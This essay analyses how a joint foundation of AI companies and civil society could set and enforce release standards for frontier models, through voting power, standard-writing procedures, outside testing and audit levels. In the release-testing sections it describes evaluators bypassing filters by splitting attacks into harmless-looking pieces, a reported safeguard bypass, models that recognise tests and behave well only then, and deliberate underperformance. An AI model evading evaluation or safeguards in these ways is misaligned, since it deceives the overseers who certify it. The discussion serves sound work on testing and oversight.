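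The table gives every coalition, first for a quota of 7 (a simple majority) and then for a quota of 8.

| Blocs voting yes | Votes | Result at 7 | Decisive at 7 | Result at 8 | Decisive at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Fails | – | Fails | – |
| Companies | 5 | Fails | – | Fails | – |
| Civil society | 3 | Fails | – | Fails | – |
| Independents | 4 | Fails | – | Fails | – |
| Companies, civil society | 8 | Passes | Both | Passes | Both |
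| Companies, independents | 9 | Passes | Both | Passes | Both |
| Civil society, independents | 7 | Passes | Both | Fails | – |
| All three | 12 | Passes | None | Passes | Companies |

At a quota of 7, any two blocs can win together. Each bloc has two of the six decisive positions and therefore a third of the power, so civil society with three seats is as strong as the companies with five. At a quota of 8, the companies have three of the five decisive positions, so they have 60% of the power on the index, while civil society and the independents have 20% each.

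A higher quota here gives the largest group a veto, although it may seem to protect minorities. At a quota of 9, civil society's votes make no difference, because the companies and the independents can pass anything together and nothing passes without both of them. The three blocs have equal power again only at a quota of 10 or more, when each has a veto.

A veto lets companies block a stricter standard, but it doesn't help them get a release approved. At a quota of 8, they still need the support of either civil society or the independents. Civil society could block a release alone only at a quota of 10. A cautious foundation could therefore set a low quota for tightening a standard and a high one for approving a release, although developers might well refuse to join on those terms.

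Members do not always vote with their group. If all 12 decided separately how to vote, each would have the same power. At either quota, the company members would together hold 42% of the voting power, the independents 33% and civil society 25%.

A more worrying possibility is that only the companies vote together, which would increase their power more than several extra seats would. They share a commercial interest in fewer delays, while a privacy group and a union may want different things. At a quota of 7, the company bloc would need any two of the other seven members to pass a proposal, while a proposal the companies opposed would need all seven. Of the 168 decisive positions on this board, the companies would have 119 and each other member seven, which puts the companies' index at 71%.

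The index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is rarely true. With three blocs and a quota of 7, civil society decides a vote only when the companies and the independents disagree. If they disagree on one vote in ten, civil society decides only that tenth, although it has a third of the power under the index. It should probably care as much about who chooses the independents as about its own seats.

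### Choosing and equipping civil society members

FINRA's board appoints its own public governors from candidates that its nominating committee recommends. NASD proposed this method in 2007, when it was about to take over the New York Stock Exchange's regulation of brokers and become FINRA. Of the 72 people and organisations that sent comments to the SEC (2007), 44 urged it to reject the plan, for various reasons. One feared that the board would become a "self-perpetuating" club. Another objected that industry representatives would choose the public's governors, and wanted investors or their representatives to choose them instead.

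The SEC approved the plan. As a partial safeguard, it required public governors to make up at least half of the nominating committee. The 2026 proposal would allow an industry majority on that committee. On a board with seven industry governors out of 13, the industry could then control both the list of candidates for the public seats and the vote that fills them.

Companies that choose their own outside advisers have run into trouble too. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) recall in *How to design an AI ethics board* that Google closed an external advisory council a week after announcing it, because of opposition to some of its members. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board that lasted longer. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board. The members had no vote with which to stop the plan, and nine of the eleven resigned.

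An AI foundation could instead let civil society groups elect their own board members, as FSC's chambers do. Somebody would still have to decide which groups may vote. Published conditions, such as open accounts and a limit on income from AI companies, would help. The same groups should also control the removal of the members they elect. FINRA's board can end a governor's term by majority vote if it decides that the governor no longer fits the category of the seat. That makes sense when a broker changes jobs, but a board with a company majority could misuse a similar power to remove a critic.

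Conflict-of-interest rules are hard to write. One commenter in 2007 pointed out that a former industry official could qualify as a public governor. In the late 1990s, NASD's by-laws classed outside directors of brokerages as non-industry members. A rule for AI would have to cover shares from an earlier job, consulting fees, grants and free access to computing power, but a very strict one would exclude many of the people outside the companies who understand the models.

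FINRA's governors serve three-year terms, generally no more than two in a row. The 2026 proposal would raise the limit from six years to nine. Longer terms would probably help civil society members most, because they have to learn on the board what company members learn at work. But spending nine years alongside company members could also make them less willing to restrain the companies.

Pay for participants matters more to civil society groups than to companies. A developer can easily afford to send a salaried specialist to every meeting, while a charity with ten employees would give up a tenth of its staff to do the same. FSC has a small fund to help members attend its assembly. A board that reviewed AI models would need to pay its members for weeks of work a year, preferably at a fixed rate from a common budget, though companies may well fund that budget.

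Even well-paid members would struggle to judge the evidence. Schuett and colleagues point out that reviewing a company's risk management takes very specific expertise, which most members of an ethics board would lack, and more time than part-time members may have. The foundation could employ technical staff who work for the whole board. The 1996 NASD order put professional staff in charge of preparing rule proposals and required them to consult interested groups even-handedly. Civil society members could also have the right to commission a test or a second opinion without the companies' consent, since they would otherwise often be voting on evidence that developers had selected.

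### Which companies get the seats

AI companies do not all want the same rules, and most of them would not get a seat on a small board. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who called the leading developers a cartel, drew his main comparison with credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the SEC gave three agencies official status and did not publish criteria for how others could earn it. Twenty-five years later there were still three, and they went on to give top ratings to securities built on risky mortgages. (A few others had gained the status in between, but mergers brought the number back down.)

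Gomez also cited European car makers, who lobbied in 1985 for an exemption from competition rules. They argued that they needed control over who could sell and repair their cars because cars were complex and safety-critical. Leading AI developers could make much the same argument about their models.

Cohere competes with the companies it criticises and would gain from weaker rules or a seat of its own. Still, the example of the rating agencies is a fair warning about closed membership. It is a weaker argument against standards in general, because a foundation could publish its membership conditions and admit any developer that met them.

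Open membership would remove only part of the disadvantage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. A board of companies that sell access through an API might also require every developer to monitor its users, which open-weight developers cannot do once anyone can download their models. The danger might justify the rule, but it would also remove a competitor, and a board without open-weight developers would have trouble convincing them that safety was the reason.

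FINRA reserves seven of its ten industry seats by firm size: three for small firms, one for mid-size firms and three for large ones. In April 2026 it had 2,847 small firms and 156 large ones, or one seat for every 949 small firms and one for every 52 large ones. Before 2007, members of NASD, FINRA's predecessor, elected most of the board, with one vote per firm. Several small firms protested at losing this system, and some critics thought a one-time payment of $35,000 to each member was an improper inducement to agree to the change. One small broker supported the change because small firms would go from one reserved seat to three.

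A foundation for AI could reserve two of the five company seats on the 12-member board for smaller and open-weight developers. If they voted separately from the three large developers, there would be four blocs, with three, two, three and four votes. At a quota of 8, passing a proposal would take any three blocs, so each would have a quarter of the voting power. The large developers could not block a proposal alone, but they could if the smaller developers voted with them. This would only work if the smaller developers were independent. A start-up that rents its computing power from a larger rival, or has taken investment from it, may not want to vote against it.

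### Whether companies should vote at all

The simplest way to prevent company control is to give companies no votes. The SEC found that the influence of regulated firms had weakened NASD's enforcement for years, which supports this approach. The usual objection is that developers know things outsiders cannot easily learn, such as how a safeguard fails in practice or how long a repair takes, and that a board without this knowledge could demand a test that does not work.

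However, knowledge alone does not justify a vote. After 1996, NASD's member firms no longer had a say in whom to prosecute, but its enforcement staff could still consult them about the market whenever they chose. A foundation could similarly question developers' engineers, or give them an advisory committee.

A better reason to give companies seats is to secure their commitment. A private foundation cannot force a developer to join, and a developer has little reason to delay a valuable model to follow a rule it had no part in making. Votes are part of what the foundation can offer in return for that commitment. This reason would be weaker if a law required developers to follow the standard. Brokers, for example, generally have to belong to FINRA whether or not they like its board, so FINRA can keep a majority of public representatives on the board without losing its members.

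The case for company votes is also much stronger for general standards than for decisions about particular models. A developer that votes on its own model has a conflict of interest, and one that votes on a rival's model could profit from delaying it. Companies could vote on the standard and leave each decision under it to staff or independent members. NASD's settlement similarly allowed the industry to hold up to half of the board seats but let only the staff decide which firms to prosecute.

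## How a release standard is written and revised

Most of the work on a standard comes before anyone votes on it. Somebody has to propose the rule, draft it, publish it for comment and answer the objections. At these stages, a group with few votes can still shape the rule if it has enough staff to take part in them.

Two organisations have written detailed rules for writing and revising standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, accredits the bodies that write American standards for products such as ladders and medical devices. Its *Essential Requirements* set out the procedure these bodies must follow, and the 2025 edition remains in force unchanged (ANSI, 2026). The ISEAL Alliance, which the Forest Stewardship Council helped to found, has a similar rulebook for sustainability schemes. The current version took effect in September 2025 (ISEAL, 2025).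 It is clearer than the previous one but no stricter.

### From request to review

Suppose a consumer group asks a joint foundation for the hypothetical hacking standard described earlier, with its 99% threshold for a developer's filters.

Under ANSI's rules, the foundation would first announce the project, explain why it is needed and name the groups it is likely to affect. Others could then object that it duplicates an existing standard. ISEAL requires written terms of reference that give the standard's scope, intended results and justification. It also requires a published summary with the timetable and the names or roles of the decision-makers.

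Next, the foundation needs a group to vote on the text. Under ANSI's traditional test of balance, no interest category may hold more than a third of the group's seats for a safety standard, or a majority for any other standard. The basic categories are producers, users and general interest. A standards body can ask ANSI to approve a different formula, and if its group is unbalanced, it must at least try to recruit members from the underrepresented categories. Under the one-third limit, AI developers could hold up to four seats on a voting group of 12, one fewer than the companies had on the 12-member board in the earlier example.

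ISEAL requires the deciding group to be open to all interested parties, include people whom the standard directly affects, and have voting thresholds that prevent any one group from controlling it, but it gives no numbers. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) reports that "balance" has no generally accepted definition and that standards bodies apply it in very different ways. Balance also depends heavily on how participants are categorized. For example, a software company that builds its products on a leading developer's model would count as a user under ANSI's scheme, although it might want the same lenient rules as the developer.

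The foundation then publishes its draft for comment. ANSI sets a minimum of 30, 45 or 60 days, depending on how easily people can get the text. ISEAL requires two rounds for a new standard and one for a revision. It considers 60 days generally adequate for the first round and 30 for the second. If few people from an affected group respond, the scheme has to consult further where necessary. It must also check that the standard is feasible, at least by asking auditors whether they could audit against it.

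The two rulebooks differ most in how they require comments to be answered. ISEAL lets a scheme group similar comments and answer each important issue once, in public. ANSI requires a written reply to each objector, with reasons, and an attempt to resolve the objection. If that fails, the objection goes to the voting members, who may change their votes. ANSI's method takes more work, but it makes it harder to overlook an awkward objection from a small charity among hundreds of others.

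ANSI defines consensus as substantial agreement among the affected interests, which means more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity. Its example voting rule requires a majority of members to vote and two thirds of those voting, excluding abstentions, to approve. If four developers on a group of 12 vote against the hacking standard and the other eight members vote for it, it passes with exactly two thirds. If one of the eight abstains, it gets seven of 11 votes, or 64%, and fails, so developers with a third of the seats could block a rule by voting together if one other member abstained.

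ISEAL requires schemes to aim for consensus and to decide in advance what they will do if they cannot reach it. European Union and World Trade Organization rules also encourage consensus, as the internet engineer Mark Nottingham points out. A foundation that wants governments to recognise its standards would therefore have good reason to seek consensus.

ANSI's rules let anyone who loses appeal, but only on procedure. The consumer group could appeal on the grounds that the foundation had ignored its objection, but not that 99% was too low. Both organisations require a review at least every five years. An American standard expires if nobody revises or reaffirms it within ten years.

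### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, tries to avoid counting votes. The chair of a working group may instead ask people to hum for or against a proposal to gauge opinion. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that a group has reached rough consensus when it has addressed every issue, even if it has not accommodated every one. The chair decides when that has happened and may go ahead even if someone still objects.

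Resnick argues that a proposal might lack rough consensus with a hundred people for it and five against, because the five may have found a flaw that nobody has answered. A proposal with five for and a hundred against might still have rough consensus, if the hundred have only repeated an objection that the group has already dealt with. This approach is a good defence against a developer that fills a meeting with friendly start-ups, and it helps a civil society group with one capable engineer and no allies.

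Rough consensus works less well when the disagreement is about values. Engineers can establish whether a set of attack requests resembles what real attackers do, but whether stopping 99% of them is enough is a value judgment. A chair who declared that question settled would be deciding it alone. Resnick describes problems even on technical matters: inexperienced chairs, disputes that keep returning, and people who leave because they think consensus has produced "horrible compromises". A joint foundation could use rough consensus to design its tests and a counted vote to set the pass mark.

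### How far standards lag behind models

ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025). IETF documents took an average of 3 years and 4 months in the sample Huitema studied for *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* (2021).

In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview went from first internal use to restricted release in 42 days. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed within months. If a new frontier model appears every three months, a standard that takes 18 to 36 months to write will arrive six to twelve models late. ISEAL's two comment periods alone total 90 days, more than twice the 42 days Anthropic took.

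Working-group drafting probably causes more delay than public comment. Of the 40 months in Huitema's average, documents spent 34 in the working group and three or four in wider consultation and final review. IETF participants mostly fit this work around other jobs, so a foundation with full-time staff could draft much faster. If it wrote a draft in four weeks, kept both of ISEAL's comment periods, spent two weeks answering comments after each and allowed two weeks for the vote, the whole process would take 160 days. That is very fast for a standard but still slow compared with the pace of AI development.

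Roberts and Ziosi, who work at Oxford, wanted to know whether the traditional international bodies could handle advanced AI. They interviewed 50 experts, chosen for the variety of their views: people who write standards at bodies such as ISO, people at rival institutions such as business consortia, and those in government and companies who use the standards. The interviews focused on standards for fairness in large language models. This sample is good for finding out what problems exist but cannot show how common each opinion is. Fairness is also a harder subject than most, so a standard on hacking might run into less trouble.

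The interviewees thought the traditional bodies had good reputations and sound procedures, but few companies were adopting their AI standards. Taking part was also very expensive. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. On the assumption above, six more frontier models would have come out by then.

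Some interviewees said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work further. Many newcomers could not attend consistently, and new members reopened questions that the group had nearly settled. This is a problem for a joint foundation, which exists to include people whom the companies would otherwise leave out. Paying the same civil society representatives to attend throughout would probably help more than inviting more representatives to occasional meetings.

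Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies like ISO should standardise "trailing-edge" matters, where good practice is already well established, and leave "leading-edge" ones to faster partners such as business consortia and government AI institutes. For example, ISO might require every developer to test models for hacking abilities and keep records, while a partner would write the test and update it as models improve.

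This is a sensible division of labour, but it would give civil society the least say over the newest and least understood risks. The quicker partners work more closely with AI companies, and some, such as the Frontier Model Forum, have no civil society members. A joint foundation could be better suited to handling these risks, provided it worked much faster than ISO.

### Expiry dates, provisional standards and urgent changes

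A foundation can also make slow procedures less damaging by changing how long its rules last. The simplest method is an expiry date, which makes people look at a document again but does not ensure that they improve it. IETF working drafts are valid for at most six months, according to the notice on Huitema's draft, but authors can renew them by posting a new version. Huston (2024), in *Making an RFC in Today's IETF*, counted 2,185 current drafts, which on average had been in the repository for 825 days and gone through six versions. That is about one version every four and a half months, within the limit. A few drafts were around 15 years old.

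The rules that apply after a release standard expires matter even more. If the standard lapses without a replacement, anyone who can block its renewal can abolish it. On the 12-member board described earlier, five companies voting together could do this if renewal required 8 votes, because the other seven members would be one vote short. To prevent this, the foundation could require that, once a standard expires, developers offer new models only to a small group of vetted users until the board agrees on a replacement. This would give companies a strong reason to negotiate.

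A provisional standard lets a foundation act before it is sure of the details. ISO publishes technical specifications on subjects where experts do not yet agree. In the hacking example, the foundation could set no pass mark for six months and only require developers to run the test and report their scores. If most scored 99.9%, a pass mark of 99% would be too low to change anything. If none got above 90%, the foundation would have to decide whether the filters or the test was at fault.

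Some problems need to be fixed even sooner than that. If somebody published a trick that defeated every developer's filters, the old test would immediately become worthless. ISEAL allows a scheme to make urgent changes without public consultation if it has defined in advance what counts as urgent, publishes its justification and includes the change in the consultation at the next review. ISEAL intends this for cases where the standard itself is causing harm. One of its examples is a ban on certain pesticides that leads farmers to use more dangerous ones not yet prohibited.

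An AI foundation would need a broader definition of an emergency that covered new attacks and newly discovered abilities. It would also need an earlier review, because under ISEAL's five-year cycle an emergency rule could stand for years before the public could comment on it. A 90-day limit, after which the board had to consult and vote, would suit AI better. The emergency procedure should probably not be available for loosening a standard, since a company close to a launch date could easily claim urgency.

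Adopting a text written elsewhere is riskier. ISO lets other organisations write a specification and submit it for approval, and it can also fast-track its own process. Roberts and Ziosi point out that both routes are still slow compared with the pace of AI development, and that the lighter scrutiny makes corporate capture more likely. The companies with the most staff will usually be the first to have a text ready.

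### An audit standards board

A more thorough approach is to revise a standard continually. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent board to do this for the standards auditors use to examine AI systems. Those standards cover the auditor's work, such as which records to inspect and what to report, whereas a release standard covers what the developer must show.

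Manheim and colleagues give several reasons why fixed standards go out of date. Within a year, OpenAI changed the model underlying ChatGPT and added images to what had been a text service. People also find new uses for old models. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT turned a language model that could only write text into an agent that pursued multi-step plans, a risk no internal audit had tested for. Progress elsewhere can make an unchanged model more dangerous, for example when better biological design tools become available. And once a test is public, its questions can end up in the training data of the models it is meant to test.

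Their board would work partly like the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules and gives guidance when new questions arise. If developers started to release models that could copy themselves to other computers, the board could tell auditors how to handle them without waiting for a full revision. It would rely mainly on principles, supported by more detailed guidance that it could change easily. A principle would require a developer to be open about whatever safety methods it had used, including ones invented after the board wrote the principle, whereas a rule might require it to disclose whether it had used one particular method.

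Companies that find safety expensive will do just enough to meet a numerical limit. Under the hypothetical standard, a developer whose filters stopped 99.1% of attack requests would have little reason to work on the remaining 0.9%. But principles can be interpreted in different ways, and a developer that wants to release a model will argue that it has met them. Manheim and colleagues accept that a board would need both numerical limits and principles.

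They also want audits to cover how a company is run, including whether staff can report dangers and stop a project. Auditors should report serious faults even if the developer has fixed them, because a company that hands over an unsafe system and waits for the auditor to find the problems has already failed. This would be a considerable change, because companies in the industry often fix faults without disclosing them.

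It is less clear whether the board would have power over releases. In one passage, Manheim and colleagues write that audits should reveal facts, while regulators and lawmakers set requirements. In another, they want standard-setters to define tests, with a model's development or release halted if it doesn't pass. Setting binding tests is much more political than reporting facts, and it needs a voting system and an appeals procedure that reporting could perhaps do without.

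The paper leaves the board's structure, funding and governance for a coalition of companies, auditors, regulators and international agencies to decide. It argues elsewhere that people harmed by AI should be represented when standard-setters discuss what to audit, but it does not list civil society in this coalition. If the companies and auditors settled these matters first, civil society groups would be joining an institution that others had designed.

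### Which harms a standard covers

The choice of which subjects a standard covers can matter more than anything in its text. A foundation might cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Another might also cover privacy, discrimination and the effects of AI on work.

Google's FARO proposal takes the narrow approach and leaves more ordinary harms mostly to existing consumer, employment, privacy and copyright law. Gondwe (2026) objects in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that Google is using this division to influence what lawmakers treat as an AI problem.

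Existing law usually depends on identifying a particular act, an injured person and somebody responsible. Gondwe argues that many harms from AI build up gradually, with no clear act, victim or responsible party. A local newspaper may lose readers because chatbots summarise its reporting, even if no chatbot copies an article. An employer may use AI to rank applicants, assign shifts and recommend dismissals. Each decision may look minor while the workers steadily lose the ability to challenge any of them.

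Google suggests that other countries could accept models FARO had approved without repeating the whole evaluation. Gondwe also worries that a government in Africa might then rely on an American body that had never checked how well a model worked in local languages.

The best defence of a narrow remit is that it can be tested. ISEAL requires the contents of a standard to be auditable, verifiable or measurable, and a tester can count how many attack requests a filter stops. Fairness is harder to measure. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. If 50% of men and 38% of women get through, the ratio is 76%, low enough to raise suspicion. But one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom. An international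 foundation could spend years on such disputes while models with dangerous hacking abilities were released unchecked.

This is a fair argument for starting with a few subjects, but it does not support the line Google draws. Some everyday harms are fairly easy to test for before release. A tester can give a model identical job applications under different names, or try to extract private addresses from it. Loss of control, which usually appears on the narrow list, is much harder to measure because a model might behave well only during tests.

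Some of Gondwe's examples, however, are poor subjects for a release standard. Whether a newspaper loses readers depends on how search companies use a model and what they pay publishers, and the developer could show little about either in advance. A more useful test for including a harm is whether the developer could act before release to reduce it and an outsider could check that it had. This test would cover some privacy and discrimination risks and leave most effects on employment to other laws.

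A foundation can work on different subjects at different speeds. It could issue a hacking standard in five months and take two years over one on discrimination, as long as the discrimination project had its own staff and timetable. Civil society groups would still need a way to start such a project. If the founders wrote a narrow list of subjects into the charter, a union with a third of the votes could not get working conditions onto the agenda. The charter could instead let any three board members start a project and let the majority decide whether to adopt the result.

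## How a model would be tested and cleared for release

Suppose a joint foundation has adopted the hacking standard, and a fictional developer, Larkfield, wants to sell API access to its new model, Heron. No existing body could take a real model through the whole process. Some of the steps are only illustrations. Others come from plans for American government regulation that OpenAI and Anthropic published in June 2026, and a private foundation could borrow them.

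### From threshold to decision

Larkfield first needs to know whether the standard applies to Heron. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This computing threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York. A small company with a dangerous model would still be exempt, and Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on abilities may make more sense as training gets cheaper. The foundation in this example already uses such a threshold, covering any model that can break into at least one of ten practice networks without human help. Heron is covered because it breaks into seven.

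Larkfield then files its evidence, including the threats it considered, its test results, its safeguards and the risk that remains. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to check a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The weakness of any such file is that the developer selects the evidence. Dario Amodei admitted in an essay that, for Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

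Outside evaluators therefore test Heron themselves. Some developers already allow this. Anthropic submits its systems to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute before deployment, and has let government testers attack prototypes of its safeguards before launch. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers of models with systemic risk need to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune (2026).

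Heron's evaluators need the version of the model that Larkfield plans to sell, to see how well its filters work. They also need a version without safeguards, to see what an attacker could do if the filters failed. They need to test both in an environment that Larkfield cannot watch, because otherwise its engineers could prepare the next version for the same test.

The two companies disagree most about what should happen next. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require a government evaluation of the most capable models before public release, but the evaluator could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself what to do. Anthropic sets out options under which an agency could fine a developer, ban it from deploying further models until it corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already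 in use. One option would limit the agency to acting on specific violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, so it could not act on its own opinion of a model.

In this example, a panel of five independent members decides, and no AI company has a vote. It can:

- clear Heron for general sale
- clear it for selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview
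- postpone the decision until Larkfield fixes a fault or supplies missing evidence
- refuse, after which Larkfield has to apply again with a changed model

The evaluators report that Heron's filters stopped 992 of 1,000 attack requests, or 99.2%, which is just enough to pass. But they also got past the filters several times by splitting an attack into harmless-looking pieces, a method not mentioned in the standard. The panel clears Heron for 200 vetted security teams and postpones general sale for 60 days while Larkfield works on the problem. The panel can do this only if the standard allows it to act on dangers outside the set test. Otherwise, it would have to clear Heron for everyone.

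The panel also sets conditions, including that Larkfield must suspend any account after five blocked attack requests. A filter that stops 99% of attack requests gives less protection than it seems to, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With a limit of five, the chance falls to about 5%, provided the attacker cannot open another account.

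After release, the foundation keeps monitoring Heron. Larkfield must report serious incidents within 15 days, the deadline in Anthropic's plan. Heron's certificate lists the model version, safety settings and type of access that the panel approved. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed the change, a process Brundage and colleagues call live certification.

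Withdrawal can be necessary soon after launch. In June 2026, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models after someone found a way to bypass the safeguards of Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only days earlier, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). A foundation that had agreed on a withdrawal procedure in advance could have moved the model back to selected users while the company fixed it.

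| Step | What happens to Heron | Source of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Heron breaks into seven of ten practice networks | Anthropic suggests an ability threshold; the networks are an illustration |
| Evidence | Larkfield files a safety case | Anthropic; Brundage and colleagues |
| Outside testing | Evaluators test Heron with and without safeguards | Partly existing practice; compulsory in both companies' plans |
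| Decision | A panel clears Heron for 200 teams | Illustration; Anthropic's options include a power to block, OpenAI's plan does not |
| Conditions | Larkfield suspends accounts after five blocked requests | Illustration |
| Monitoring | Larkfield reports incidents, and changes trigger a review | Anthropic; Brundage and colleagues |

### How much a clean test proves

Heron's score of 99.2% is only an estimate. If the evaluators drew their 1,000 requests at random from a much larger secret store, a filter that stops only 98.5% of the whole store would still score 99% or better on about 12% of draws. If Larkfield could test such a filter five times, with a fresh draw each time, it would have about a 46% chance of passing at least once. The foundation should therefore count every attempt. It should also choose the evaluators, since a developer could otherwise look for a lenient one. Anthropic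 suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random.

Rare behaviour is harder to measure. Suppose Heron has a 1 in 1,000 chance, in each independent run, of attacking a computer that nobody asked it to attack. Evaluators who do 1,000 runs have about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of never seeing such an attack. They need about 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Evaluators may be able to afford that many runs, but customers will run the model far more often. If they run it ten million times a day, behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs would occur about 10,000 times a day. Behaviour that occurs once in a million runs would still occur ten times a day, and evaluators would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

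These figures are optimistic because they assume that test runs resemble real use. A thousand runs of one prompt cannot reveal behaviour that only a different prompt triggers. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If Heron recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, its rate of bad behaviour during testing falls to one in 10,000. A thousand runs would then miss the problem about 90% of the time. The evaluators would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, and no number of runs would be enough if Heron recognised every test.

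The usual precedent is Volkswagen, which designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*). Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call the difficulty of making AI evaluations proof against deception the "Volkswagen problem". An AI developer could cheat in a similar way by giving evaluators a safer model than the one it sells, but a model might also behave differently under test without its developer intending it. Evaluators would need a different check for each possibility. They could detect a substituted model by comparing the statistical signature of the model they tested with that of the one on sale, and they could examine a model's internal workings for signs that it was deliberately underperforming.

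Even an accurate test result can go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer can change the risk by giving a model a new tool, relaxing a filter or sending some users' requests to a different version. Users also find abilities that the testers missed, as the makers of AutoGPT did.

### Certifying the developer as well as the model

One response is to certify how the developer works. Auditors could check whether it tests every change, whether staff can stop a release and whether anyone reads the safety alerts. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that regulators should focus on the company because it produces many models, often in quick succession. He also thinks future models may change daily or even continuously, and may differ for every user, which would leave no fixed version of Heron to certify.

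But a developer with excellent procedures can still build a dangerous model. Auditors might also check only whether a company follows its own safety framework, as under Google's FARO plan. Ball accepts this criticism as legitimate, but replies that the leading developers are currently best placed to write these frameworks, and that auditors working inside several companies would gradually learn what good practice looks like. That may be true, but learning this would take years, and a foundation would have to make decisions about models in the meantime.

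Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors mostly trust what the company tells them about itself, while at the highest they assume it may be trying to deceive them. The cost estimates in the table are very rough. The dates are forecasts from January 2026, and those for the top two levels depended on heavy investment starting soon.

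| Level | Length | Access | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions; some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that are hard to draw out; anything the company hides | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to model internals; logs, safety records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
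| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring system; collusion | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 |

After an AAL-1 audit, evaluators could report that they found no evidence of a dangerous ability in three weeks of API access. After an AAL-2 audit, they could add that they had repeated some of the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think AAL-4 might eventually be strong enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

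Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate models, and Brundage runs a non-profit that promotes auditing, so they have some stake in the idea. Still, the paper openly acknowledges how little AAL-1 can establish, and it would not count as an audit in some other industries.

An AAL-2 audit takes months, which is too long to repeat for every release. Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny before deployment, about as long as OpenAI spent evaluating GPT-4. If a new frontier model comes out every three months, a model held back for six would be two generations old when it was released.

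The foundation could combine the two approaches. A developer with a current AAL-2 certificate for the whole company would need only a six-week test of each new model, because the evaluators would already know the developer's systems and staff. A developer without one would have to wait for a full audit. This would give companies a commercial reason to accept the deeper inspection.

### Deadlines and the cost of delay

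Frontier models are very expensive to train, and Ball argues that developers recoup much of the cost in the first few months of broad access, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay in releasing a model shortens that period.

Suppose Heron cost $2 billion to train and would earn $100 million a week, after running costs, for 26 weeks. Larkfield would make $2.6 billion, $600 million more than training cost. If the release were delayed six weeks and the earning period still ended on the original date, that profit would disappear. Each hour of delay would cost about $600,000, as much as the most expensive AAL-1 audit in Brundage and colleagues' estimate. Larkfield would therefore gain from a foundation with plenty of evaluators, even if they were sometimes idle.

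The loss would be smaller if competitors had to wait too. If every new model spent six weeks in review, the models that replace Heron would also arrive later, so its profitable period would be mostly delayed rather than shortened. This benefit would shrink if some competitors stayed outside the foundation.

Ball was writing during the restrictions on GPT-5.6 in June 2026, when nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Ball was also about to join OpenAI. The argument is most convincing against open-ended delay, and a review with published requirements and a six-week limit would avoid much of the problem. Ball also thinks developers can improve their safeguards only through large-scale use by real people. If so, the panel should usually clear a model for selected users rather than postpone its release, and should widen access as soon as the evidence allows.

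A deadline needs a rule for what happens when the evaluators miss it. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer could deploy its model without penalty if the government had not finished in time, whether because of staff shortages, lack of hardware or "other constraints". Commenting on the plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that the requirement would be weakest when the evaluators were busiest. A developer might also gain by answering the evaluators' questions slowly. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead.

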